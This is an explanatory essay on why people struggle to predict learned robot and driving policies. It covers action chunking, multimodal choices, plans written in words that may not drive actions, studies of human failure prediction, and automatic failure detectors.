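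General knowledge can be enough if it gives operators a rule they can follow without knowing what the system is doing at that moment, such as braking for anyone who may enter the car's path without waiting to see what the car does. In its preliminary report, quoted by KQED, the NTSB relayed Uber's statement that the car did not make emergency braking manoeuvres under computer control and was not designed to alert the operator. This statement simplified how the software worked, since the car could sometimes brake quite hard and did sound an alert at the end. But the simple version would probably have been safer advice for an operator than the full list of conditions, because an operator who followed it would not count on the car for an emergency stop or a warning.

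Under this rule, a company that is testing software learns less about what the car can do, because operators who always brake early will often interrupt it when it would have responded correctly. Uber expected operators to intervene when a collision was truly imminent, so they had to judge how long they could safely wait.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed several of the limits, so operators no longer had to allow for them. The software kept an object's history when its classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when braking could only make the impact less severe. Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software and reported that the car would have begun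 to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also put a second person back in the car and limited the tests to 25 mph.

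## Why learned robot policies surprise the people watching them

Investigators could trace much of what the car did in Tempe to rules that Uber's engineers wrote, such as the one that discarded an object's earlier positions. A learned policy has no such rules to look up, so people have to predict its behaviour mostly from what they have seen the robot do. That can mislead them in several ways.

### From camera image to movement

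π0.5, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which means that it is a learned policy built on a network that already handles images and text. In the experiments by Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, its action chunks held 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, so a chunk covered one second. Robots commonly execute about half of a chunk before they switch to a new one.

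The policy represents a probability distribution over chunks instead of computing a single best one. Given the current images and instruction, some movements are likely and others are unlikely. The robot can make only one movement at a time, so the software draws one sample from the distribution.

π0.5 draws its samples by a method called flow matching. The software first fills the whole chunk with random numbers, which would make the arm twitch meaninglessly if the robot executed them. The network then computes a direction in which to change these numbers. The software changes them a little, and the network computes a new direction from the result. With n steps, each step is

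new chunk = old chunk + (1/n) × v(old chunk, observation, τ)

where v is the network's output and τ runs from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished chunk. Black and colleagues used five steps. Diffusion policies work in a similar way, by repeatedly removing noise from a random starting chunk.

In flow matching, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and observation produce the same chunk of actions. Some diffusion policies also add a little fresh noise at each denoising step. Two runs of the same task can therefore differ because the noise or the images differed, and a person watching usually cannot tell which.

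### When there are several good movements

Suppose several people teach a robot to reach past a vase, some going around it on the left and others on the right. Their demonstrations form a distribution with one peak on the left, another on the right and almost nothing in between. Statisticians call this a multimodal distribution and call each peak a mode, but this sense of "mode" is unrelated to the modes of an autopilot.

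A simple network trained to minimise average squared error would output an action between the two peaks, and the arm would hit the vase. Averaging can also leave a robot stuck. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated task with goals placed symmetrically around the starting point. A policy that could represent only one peak averaged the opposite goals and barely moved, while a diffusion policy went to different goals on different runs.

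The same problem can arise when software averages successive chunks to make the movement smoother. Black and colleagues tried this on 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, and it did badly even with no delay in computing the chunks. On real robots with an extra delay of 100 milliseconds or more, averaging made the arms swing so strongly that it triggered the robot's protective stop. The delay may have caused some of the swinging, but it cannot explain the poor results in the simulations that had no delay.

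### Passing a chair on the left or right

Suppose a policy steers a robot to the left of a chair with probability 0.7 and to the right with probability 0.3. If the passes are independent, an operator who watches three of them will see the robot go left every time with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

If a robot has a 30% chance of passing on the right each time, an operator who has seen it pass only on the left may wrongly conclude that it always goes left, and stand on the right. The operator would have to watch nine passes before the chance of seeing only left passes fell below 5%.

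The robot could also change sides during a single pass. Suppose it computes four chunks before it is too close to the chair to switch, and picks a side independently for each chunk. The probability that all four picks are left is 0.7⁴ = 0.240, and the probability that all four are right is 0.3⁴ = 0.008. The chance of at least one switch is therefore 1 − 0.240 − 0.008 = 0.752.

This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3 as the robot moves, but neither is likely to be quite true. Once the robot has moved left, its camera shows the chair further to the right, and most people who demonstrated the task from that position will have kept going left. If each chunk after the first has a 95% chance of keeping to the same side, the chance of a switch falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

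Engineers still have to deal with policies that switch between strategies. *SEAM* (2026) describes how action chunks computed from independent noise can follow incompatible strategies, such as grasping an object from above and then from the side, even when the observations are similar. Each strategy may be fine by itself, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that switching between them where two chunks meet can cause a large jump in the robot's commands.

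A simple remedy is to execute more of each chunk so that the robot switches less often, but it then reacts later to anything new. Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking, which computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The software keeps the actions that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready unchanged, and makes the rest of the new chunk fit them, much as an image editor fills in a missing part of a photograph. Later actions from the old chunk also influence the new one, but less the further ahead they are, so the robot can still respond to new images.

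The method was tested on six real tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match. The robot kept its speed with added delays of up to 200 milliseconds, while a robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower. The tests measured speed and success, not how often the robot changed its strategy. According to *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), the method encourages "partial agreement" with the earlier actions, so it should make changes of strategy rarer without ruling them out. With this method, the software also always holds some planned movement that the robot has yet to make, which matters when an operator takes over.

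### Policies that always go the same way

The chair example also assumes that the trained policy keeps both peaks. Recent experiments suggest that many policies lose all but one.

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to make a robot turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, a task in which clockwise and anticlockwise turns work equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so the data were perfectly balanced. Each policy still turned the block mostly in one direction, in 97.6% of runs on average, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The main direction differed between policies, although the researchers had changed only the random seed for training.

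The usual way of collecting demonstrations may partly explain these surprises. A robot almost never records the same images twice, so the data contain only one action for each observation. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, point out that such data fit both a policy that chooses at random between left and right and a very different one that always goes left for one image and right for a slightly different one.

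They tested this on an artificial task with four equally good actions for every observation. When they trained a policy on 1,000 observations with one example action each, it produced only one of the four actions for each training observation. With 10 observations and 100 example actions each, it produced all four about equally often. With 100,000 observations, one example action each was enough to produce the same variety.

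Policies may therefore be more random where they have a lot of data about similar situations. This could help explain why averaging did so badly in the simulations by Black and colleagues, who had a million recorded steps for each task from six expert policies. But Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that the standard simulated tests for robots contain few situations where the same observation calls for several different actions.

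A policy whose action distribution has a single peak can look random to an operator if small changes in the input move that peak sharply. The robot may pass the chair on the left, then on the right after somebody moves the chair by a centimetre. An operator can estimate the odds of random behaviour by watching more passes, but if the behaviour depends on a small visual detail, the operator also has to work out which detail matters.

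### Cameras, instructions and updates

A learned policy can fail after a change that would matter little to a person. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a set of simulated tests that change one aspect of a task at a time. Policies did worst when the camera or the robot's starting position changed, and better with new lighting and backgrounds. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose success rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, 1.1 when the background changed and 0.5 when the images were noisy. When the camera moved, the success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8%.

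A remote operator might not notice that someone had knocked the camera, because people adjust easily to a slightly different view. The operator would then see a robot that had worked all morning start missing the cup for no obvious reason. The comparison depends on how far the tests moved the camera and how much they changed the lighting. It also measures failure, which surprises people only if they expected the robot to succeed.

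Learned policies can also surprise people in how they respond to instructions. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a policy called π0 did 12% worse when the researchers rephrased its instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, changes of wording lowered the policies' scores by about 25 points on average, less than most of the other changes did. The paper's explanation is that the policies take cues from the scene and rely less on the instruction than people expect, so the smaller drop isn't good evidence that they understand language. An operator could watch such a robot carry out many instructions correctly and discover the problem only when the instruction and the scene point to different tasks.

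A policy can also follow a familiar sequence when the situation calls for something else. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the robot was told to put a lemon in a basket when the lemon was already in the basket. The camera showed this, but the arm was in its usual starting position, and the policy did not use the images to track which step came next.

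Finally, a new version of a policy may behave differently. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025), an operator stood by while a robot tried to put a pen in a box. When the robot was about to fail, the operator took over and corrected it, and the researchers added the corrections to the training data. With a camera on the arm, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. The policy succeeded in all 10 after one round of corrections and in 9 after a second.

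An operator who had learned to step in on most attempts would have interrupted the second policy needlessly. The single failure after the second round is too little evidence that the policy got worse. A robot's behaviour can also change while its success rate stays the same. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data turned the block in opposite directions, so a company could retrain a robot, find that it succeeds as often as before and not notice that it now passes people on the other side. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this surprises anyone, but an operator's experience with the old version would not prepare them for such a change.

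### Plans written in words

A pilot can read a mode label to see what an autopilot is doing. The closest equivalent in some learned policies is a written plan. DeepThinkVLA, a policy that moves objects with a robot arm, writes a short text before every chunk of ten actions. One text described a stove and the arm's position, and ended with "Turn the knob on the stove."

The robot's written plan may be less reliable than an autopilot's mode label, even though it looks more informative. An autopilot's label normally reports a setting that determines what the aircraft does. The robot's network produces the plan before it produces an action, and the action may depend only slightly on the plan. The indicator at Three Mile Island at least showed what the control system had commanded, which a written plan may not do.

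A robot's written plan can predict its movement without causing it. Prediction may be enough for an operator who only wants to know what the robot will do next, but an operator who wants to correct the robot by editing its plan needs the plan to cause the movement. Even an operator who never edits the plan has some reason to care whether it causes the movement, because a plan that is only correlated with the movement may stop predicting it in an unusual situation.

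Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish text that improves a policy's performance from text that reflects how the policy selected its action. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, before and after further training. The training often improved the planned path even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not good evidence that the explanations have improved.

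### Tests on robot arms

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked whether DeepThinkVLA's gripper did what the text described. About 81% of the texts mentioned intending to grasp or release something. During the chunk that followed, the gripper moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of these cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%.

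Not all of the 76.1% are failures. A gripper that is already closed cannot close much further, and the arm may need several chunks to reach an object before grasping it. The researchers also identified intentions by keywords, so some texts may have mentioned a release that was due later. It is harder to explain why, when the text mentioned a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%.

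The researchers then used a second model to steer the text towards correct statements. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a smaller test of 100 runs, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own text and 90 times with gibberish.

However, another experiment on the same policy found that the text does have an effect. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated tasks that share the same scene, so only the words indicate which task the robot should do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the robot's own text or in both, and ran each combination 600 times.

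| Instruction | Robot's text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction, and correcting the text raised the success rate by 47.8 points, so the text must have affected where the arm went. But the success rate was still 38 points below normal, so the text did not control the arm completely. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points.

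The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks where language matters most. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene shows more of what the robot should do, wrong names in the text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. The test with 100 runs could easily have missed an effect of that size. The text could also influence which object the arm goes to without showing when the gripper will close. It might help an operator watching the arm with the cup somewhat in predicting whether the arm will go to the shelf or the sink, but it would be a poor guide to when the cup will drop.

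A large drop in success after a robot's plan is changed does not always mean that the robot was following the plan. In tests of another policy, *CoTinyVLA* (2026), success fell by 45 points when researchers replaced the plan with a contradictory one, and by 40 points when they left it empty. Much of the drop may have come from giving the network an input unlike its training data, rather than from the robot carrying out the wrong plan.

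A robot's plan can be correct and still falsely reassure the person reading it, because the robot may not follow it. Wu and colleagues trained a policy that wrote correct plans every time on familiar tasks, and most of its failures happened because its movements did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese. The researchers reduced this problem by sampling ten possible sequences of movements, simulating the result of each, and asking a separate vision-language model which result matched the plan. This raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 8%. But the method needs a simulation accurate enough to show what each movement would do, which is much harder to get outside a simulated test.

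### Tests on driving models

Driving models show even more clearly that a model's text can predict its movement without causing it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a model called ORION. At low speeds, its planned movement agreed with its text 96.5% of the time when the text called for acceleration and 85.7% when it called for slowing down, so an operator would have found the text a good guide.

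The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at other moments. This shortened the distance the car planned to travel in 81.9% of cases. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the figure was 81.4%. Replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over had an even larger effect. The text affected ORION's plan regardless of its meaning, so an operator who rewrote the text to correct the car could not expect the car to follow the new text.

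Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, drove in a way that matched its text less often, but its driving did respond to the text's meaning. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead while the road was empty, the model slowed down and travelled about 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. Karnik and colleagues also found that correcting the model's text in 300 difficult simulated scenes reduced the share that ended in a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%.

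But Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a case where the same model's text changed far more than its driving. They placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. The change in distance was small partly because the vehicle was so close that most plans already involved braking almost to a stop, though too late to avoid hitting it. Still, a person reading the texts would have thought the car was responding to two very different situations, though its plans were nearly the same.

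These results fit together if the text has a real effect, but a much smaller one than the other inputs. On the empty road, the cameras showed no reason to slow down, so the text had little to compete with. Cercola and colleagues found that the planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had recently been going. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the texts of four driving models, including ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. They found that changing the meaning moved the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did.

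A designer who wants to show operators a robot's written plan would therefore have to test how well the plan predicts that robot's movements, and test again after each update. Otherwise, operators may trust the plan more than a mode label because it is written in full sentences, when they should probably trust it less.

### Removing the randomness

Developers could avoid some surprises by making the policy deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input. One way is to use the same starting noise for every chunk. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) proposes this for existing policies, but it chooses the noise to make the robot succeed more often, not to make it more predictable. Fixing the random seed has a weaker effect, because it repeats the same series of noises on every run but still gives each chunk a different one.

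Another option is to train a policy that outputs a single action without any noise. Datres and colleagues found that such policies remain competitive on standard simulated tests. These policies would be riskier when some demonstrations pass a vase on the left and others on the right, because the policy could average the two paths and steer into the vase.

A deterministic policy would be easier to investigate after a surprise. An engineer could feed the recorded images back in, get the same movement, and then change one thing at a time to see what caused the movement. If a robot does choose between left and right at random, a deterministic policy would also remove the 30% chance that it chooses differently in an identical situation.

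However, identical situations rarely occur outside a computer, and even with fixed noise, a small movement of the chair can shift the output from the left peak to the right one. Fixing the noise would change almost nothing for some policies, because they are already nearly deterministic. When Zhang and colleagues gave their standard policies 256 different starting noises for the same observation, the outputs matched an average of only 2.6 different demonstrated movements. Even so, someone who had watched one of these policies could still be wrong about which way the next policy would turn the block.

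Holding the noise fixed also doesn't prevent surprises from a knocked camera, a misread instruction or an update. Even a deterministic machine can be unpredictable to the person in charge of it. The autopilot in Sarter and Woods's simulator followed fixed rules, yet it surprised pilots who had trained on it.

Giving up the alternatives also has a drawback. If a box blocks the left side of the chair, a policy that can only go left may get stuck, even though some of the people who taught it went right. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues want to preserve the rarer choices, and their changes to training made these at least six times as common on three tasks. Wu and colleagues' method for matching movements to plans also needs several different movements to choose from. Making a robot more flexible in this way may therefore make it harder for an operator to predict.

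## How well people predict when a learned system will fail

Predicting whether a robot will fail may be enough to supervise it well, because the operator then knows when to step in. The operator does not have to predict every movement. Researchers test how well people predict failure by showing them a task, or the first part of an attempt, and asking whether the system will succeed or whether they would take control.

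### Scoring the predictions

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but it can mislead. If a robot succeeds 85% of the time, someone who always answers "success" is 85% accurate and never detects a failure. Suppose another operator makes predictions about 100 attempts by the same robot:

| | Robot fails | Robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator predicts failure | 12 (hits) | 17 (false alarms) |
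| Operator predicts success | 3 (misses) | 68 |

This operator is only 80% accurate overall but much more useful. They predicted 12 of the 15 failures, a hit rate of 80%, and mistook 17 of the 85 successes for coming failures, a false alarm rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on failures and on successes, is 80% for this operator and 50% for the person who always answers "success".

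People can also estimate the probability that the robot will succeed at each attempt. Their estimates are calibrated if the robot succeeds in about 70% of the attempts they give a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. But if the robot succeeds in 85% of attempts overall, someone who says "85%" before every attempt is perfectly calibrated, even though their estimates don't distinguish the attempts where they should step in.

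The right moment to step in also depends on how bad a failure is compared with a takeover. If a broken vase is as bad as 20 takeovers, the operator should take over whenever the chance of failure is above 5%. Most of the attempts the operator interrupts would have succeeded, so a high false alarm rate can be a sign of sensible caution.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin classified objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the correct one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if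 Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when Marvin was wrong to earn much.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. They made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour did not matter. People earned less when the rule for Marvin's errors had more parts, such as "red squares and small circles". They also generally earned less when the objects had more features.

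Randomness made the boundary harder to learn. Participants still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and always right about the others. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of participants who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may partly explain this last result. Outside the rule, accepting an answer earned 4 cents if Marvin was always right there, but an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) if Marvin was wrong 15% of the time. Participants who computed everything in the second case therefore lost little. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove spam, so people in general may learn less well than these results suggest.

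A robot's error boundary is probably harder to learn than any in this game, where the objects had a few visible features. For example, failures caused by a camera knocked out of position could look random to the operator even if they followed a strict rule.

### Updates that make the AI better and the team worse

Bansal and colleagues also describe a related experiment in which a more accurate update to an AI could make the person and the AI perform worse together. This can happen when the new version makes mistakes in cases where people have learned to trust the old one.

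Under the game's payoffs, an update that makes Marvin more accurate can reduce a participant's earnings. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 small circles out of 100 objects, and a participant who has learned this accepts only the other 80 answers, earning 320 cents. An update then makes Marvin right about small circles but wrong about ten large squares. Marvin's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but a participant who keeps the old habits now accepts 70 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and earns 120 cents.

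Developers can check for this by measuring backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The check is harder for a robot whose behaviour varies between runs, because the developer has to repeat each task many times with both versions. A company that updates its robots weekly, as Weave does with Isaac 0, would have to run these tests every week.

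### Generalising from a single answer

Many people form expectations of an AI from much less experience than Marvin's users had. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

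For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than a right one. When they did generalise, they were sometimes wrong. Participants who saw that Llama-2 70B had correctly calculated an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model got the arithmetic question wrong.

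Vafa and colleagues then trained a model to predict people's expectations, and compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models. For users who would rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is fairly weak, because the best model in the 99% comparison scored only 0.392, and each score came from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. These language models are also long out of date, though the way people generalise may have changed less.

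Later work suggests that such errors arise because people expect an AI to struggle with the same things that humans find hard, as Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. The 911 participants who predicted its performance still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as when people predicted another person's performance. Participants also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed a problem that humans find easy than when it failed a hard one.

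### Watching half a landing

Predicting how a machine will move is closer to an operator's job than predicting how it will answer a question. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played 30 rounds of a video game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They then watched recorded landings, some flown by a neural network and some by a person. Each recording stopped 50 to 75% of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback between guesses. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

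| | Network succeeded | Network failed | Person succeeded | Person failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students told who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Students not told | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Students who knew that the network was flying missed about 46% of its failures and gave a false alarm for about 38% of its successes. Tossing a coin would give 50% for both.

The researchers had adjusted the game so that the network and the human pilot were about equally good at landing, but the two flew differently. People often steadied the craft in the centre before they came down. The network tended to fly outside the flags and then slide the craft along the ground between them, so a landing that looked like a failure could be its normal method. The students were worse at predicting the network whether or not they knew who was flying, so the cause was probably its flying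 style rather than their opinion of AI.

The students did not notice the difference. They estimated that they had guessed right about as often for the network as for the person. An operator who makes this mistake sees no reason to leave a larger safety margin for the robot than for a human colleague.

People may also judge their own performance more accurately than an AI's. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take 43 seconds with AI help, but the tasks took 86. They predicted 99 seconds for working alone, and the actual time was 94. The study measured speed, not failure, but it suggests that knowing a task well does not make a person good at predicting how an AI will affect it.

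### Robots that follow spoken or written requests

Very few researchers have tested how well people predict when vision-language-action models will fail. The main study is *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, by Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026). They knew of no earlier evaluation of such models with non-experts. They analysed answers from 101 people about 16 household tasks that robots had attempted in real tests of OpenVLA and two other learned policies.

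For each task, participants read a request, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, and saw a picture of the robot before it started. They could also get up to four pieces of information: the robot's success rate on the task, a description of how it was likely to fail, and the same two facts for a similar task. After rating their confidence, they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, with the outcome chosen at random according to its real success rate.

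Only the success rate on the requested task significantly improved the predictions. Participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always answering "success" would have done about as well. But the researchers inferred the predictions from how confident participants said they were. They counted people who agreed that they were confident of success as predicting success, and everyone else, including those who chose "neutral", as predicting failure. The participants may therefore have known somewhat more than the score reflects.

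Participants may also have been overconfident. When they reported the highest confidence in a robot, the success rate they had seen averaged only about 76%. However, the highest rating was "strongly agree" rather than a probability, and some people may use it for anything more likely than not.

The researchers presented measured success rates as the robot's own estimates. A real robot asked to do something new would have to estimate its chances, and the estimate could be much less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had language models predict their success on 1,140 coding tasks, and every model was overconfident. If robots overestimate their chances in the same way, showing their estimates to operators could make the operators overconfident too.

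Most participants found the descriptions of likely failures useful, but the descriptions did not significantly improve their predictions. A description may still help in a way the study did not measure. Sheidlower and colleagues point out that someone who knows a robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it.

The participants made their predictions before the robot moved, so the study does not show how well an operator can spot a failure during an attempt. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) originally set out to study a closer question, whether the videos some policies generate of what they predict will happen help reveal a coming mistake. The researchers had planned to use human viewers but replaced them with two vision-language models, whose answers were too unreliable to settle the question.

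### Choosing what to show the operator

The better evidence on decisions about when to take control comes from simpler learned policies. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) reasoned that people learn little from watching a car on an empty road, because almost anything it does there is safe. They wanted to show people critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal.

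Their driving policies learned by trial and error in a simulator. The training also produced a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the car takes action a in state s. A state counts as critical if

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the highest and average values are taken over all possible actions, and t is a threshold. On an empty road the two values are almost equal. When the car in front brakes hard, the best action is much better than the average one, and the difference is large.

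Sixty participants learned about two driving policies. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse one about once in 640. The worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Some participants saw what each policy did in ten critical states, others saw what it did in randomly chosen states, and the rest watched a minute of continuous driving. All then looked at pictures of traffic and rated how likely they would be to take control.

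Participants who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference between the policies. An operator who has only watched a robot work for a while may know less about its weaknesses than they think.

Seeing the critical states also made people less willing to take control from either policy in critical situations. This helps when the policy can handle the situation, but the worse policy failed in some critical situations, so seeing the critical states could also lead people to trust a policy too much.

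Participants in an earlier experiment with the video game Pong often took control needlessly. Even among those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar critical situations, almost half said they would take over. Taking over apparently carried no penalty, so they may have been cautious rather than mistaken about the policy.

The method is harder to apply to a robot arm trained to imitate people, because that training usually produces no Q function. Huang and colleagues offer another definition, under which a state is critical if the policy strongly favours a few actions. But many robot policies do almost the same thing every time in a given situation, as Zhang and colleagues found with the T-shaped block, so nearly every state would count as critical for them.

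### Automatic failure detectors

Software can also monitor for failures. The detector in *RAFAIL* (2026) uses camera images and the policy's estimates of its own progress and of which relationships between objects matter at that moment. For a robot holding a cup, one such relationship might be the cup's position relative to the gripper. The detector scores how unusual each relationship looks and outputs a failure signal at every time step. An operator normally cannot see the policy's internal estimates.

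No study seems to have tested people and a detector on early warning of failures in the same robot attempts. The nearest figures come from different tasks. The progress alarm by Bhardwaj and colleagues scored 0.78, and the students who knew that the network was flying would score about 0.58 on the same scale. The students had little practice, got no feedback and saw only part of each landing, so this doesn't show that detectors are better than people.

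Once an attempt is over, people and software judge about equally well whether it succeeded. In *PROVE* (2026), a person judged whether simulated robots had completed their tasks, and a second person agreed on 95.4% of a sample of 1,000 attempts. An automatic evaluator agreed with the benchmark's labels on 96.83% of attempts. Failures are therefore fairly easy to recognise after they happen, but hard to see early enough to act.

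Software can also predict a robot's average performance quite well. The system in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) takes the first image of an attempt and the policy's commands, and generates a video of what it predicts will happen. GPT-5 then judges whether the video shows a success. Across six policies with 90 attempts each, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This would help a company choose between policies, but it is less useful to an operator, who has to decide about one attempt at a time, because missed failures and false alarms can cancel out in an average.

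False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts. If the robot fails in 2% of attempts, then 1,000 attempts include 20 failures, and the detector catches 16. It also gives 98 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are real. If the robot failed half the time, 89% of the detector's alarms would be real. Operators who learn that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

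Operators can also make mistakes by believing a faulty detector. In *Watch For Failing Objects*, a study of autonomous cars, participants correctly identified most real problems but also raised many false alarms. The researchers concluded that the AI's faulty assessments had influenced the participants, even though they had full information about what was really there. An operator who sees a detector's output may repeat its mistakes, so the two are not independent checks.

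Some researchers have tried to use people's facial expressions as a warning of failure. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) released recordings of 29 people watching videos of robots and humans, cut off before the outcome. Each person guessed whether the situation would end well or badly. A neural network used to infer these guesses from about two seconds of facial video scored 0.564, where 0.5 is chance, though some competing teams did better. These scores measure only how well a system inferred people's guesses, and the paper does not report how often the guesses were right.

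### Why easy-looking tasks go wrong without warning

An operator who watches a robot fold a shirt and then fail to pick up a spoon is likely to be surprised, because a person who can fold a shirt can also pick up a spoon. For a learned policy, the spoon may be harder if the training data contained many shirts and few spoons. If people judge robots the way participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's study judged ChatGPT, they will watch closely during tasks that are hard for humans and relax during tasks that are easy for humans.

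A robot can also respond to an instruction without following it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes policies that still tended to reach for the original object after researchers changed the instruction to name a different one. The new wording changed the policies' predicted actions, and a linear probe could read the new target from the network's internal activity. An operator who saw the robot's movement change after a new instruction could reasonably conclude that the robot had understood it. A display based on the probe could make this worse, because it might show the correct object while the arm reached for the wrong one.

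Other failures give almost no early sign. If a robot grips a cup slightly off-centre, the attempt may look normal until the cup slips. An operator who waited for clearer evidence would predict more accurately but have less time to act. The same would have been true of an operator in Tempe who waited to see whether the car slowed down.

### Practice and feedback

Feedback helped the people who worked with Marvin, at least when Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule. Dreyfuss and Raux tested a choice closer to an operator's. Their 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should solve a mathematics problem. People solved 78% of the blue problems but only 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. After each decision, participants learned whether the person or AI they had chosen had solved the problem.

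The best strategy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, only 55% of participants chose this strategy by the end, and 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem. When the AI appeared as a "black box" without human features, 73% chose the best strategy and 15% gave the AI both kinds. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a human-like presentation encourages people to judge the AI by human standards. A robot with a name and a face might have the same effect, but their experiment did not include one.

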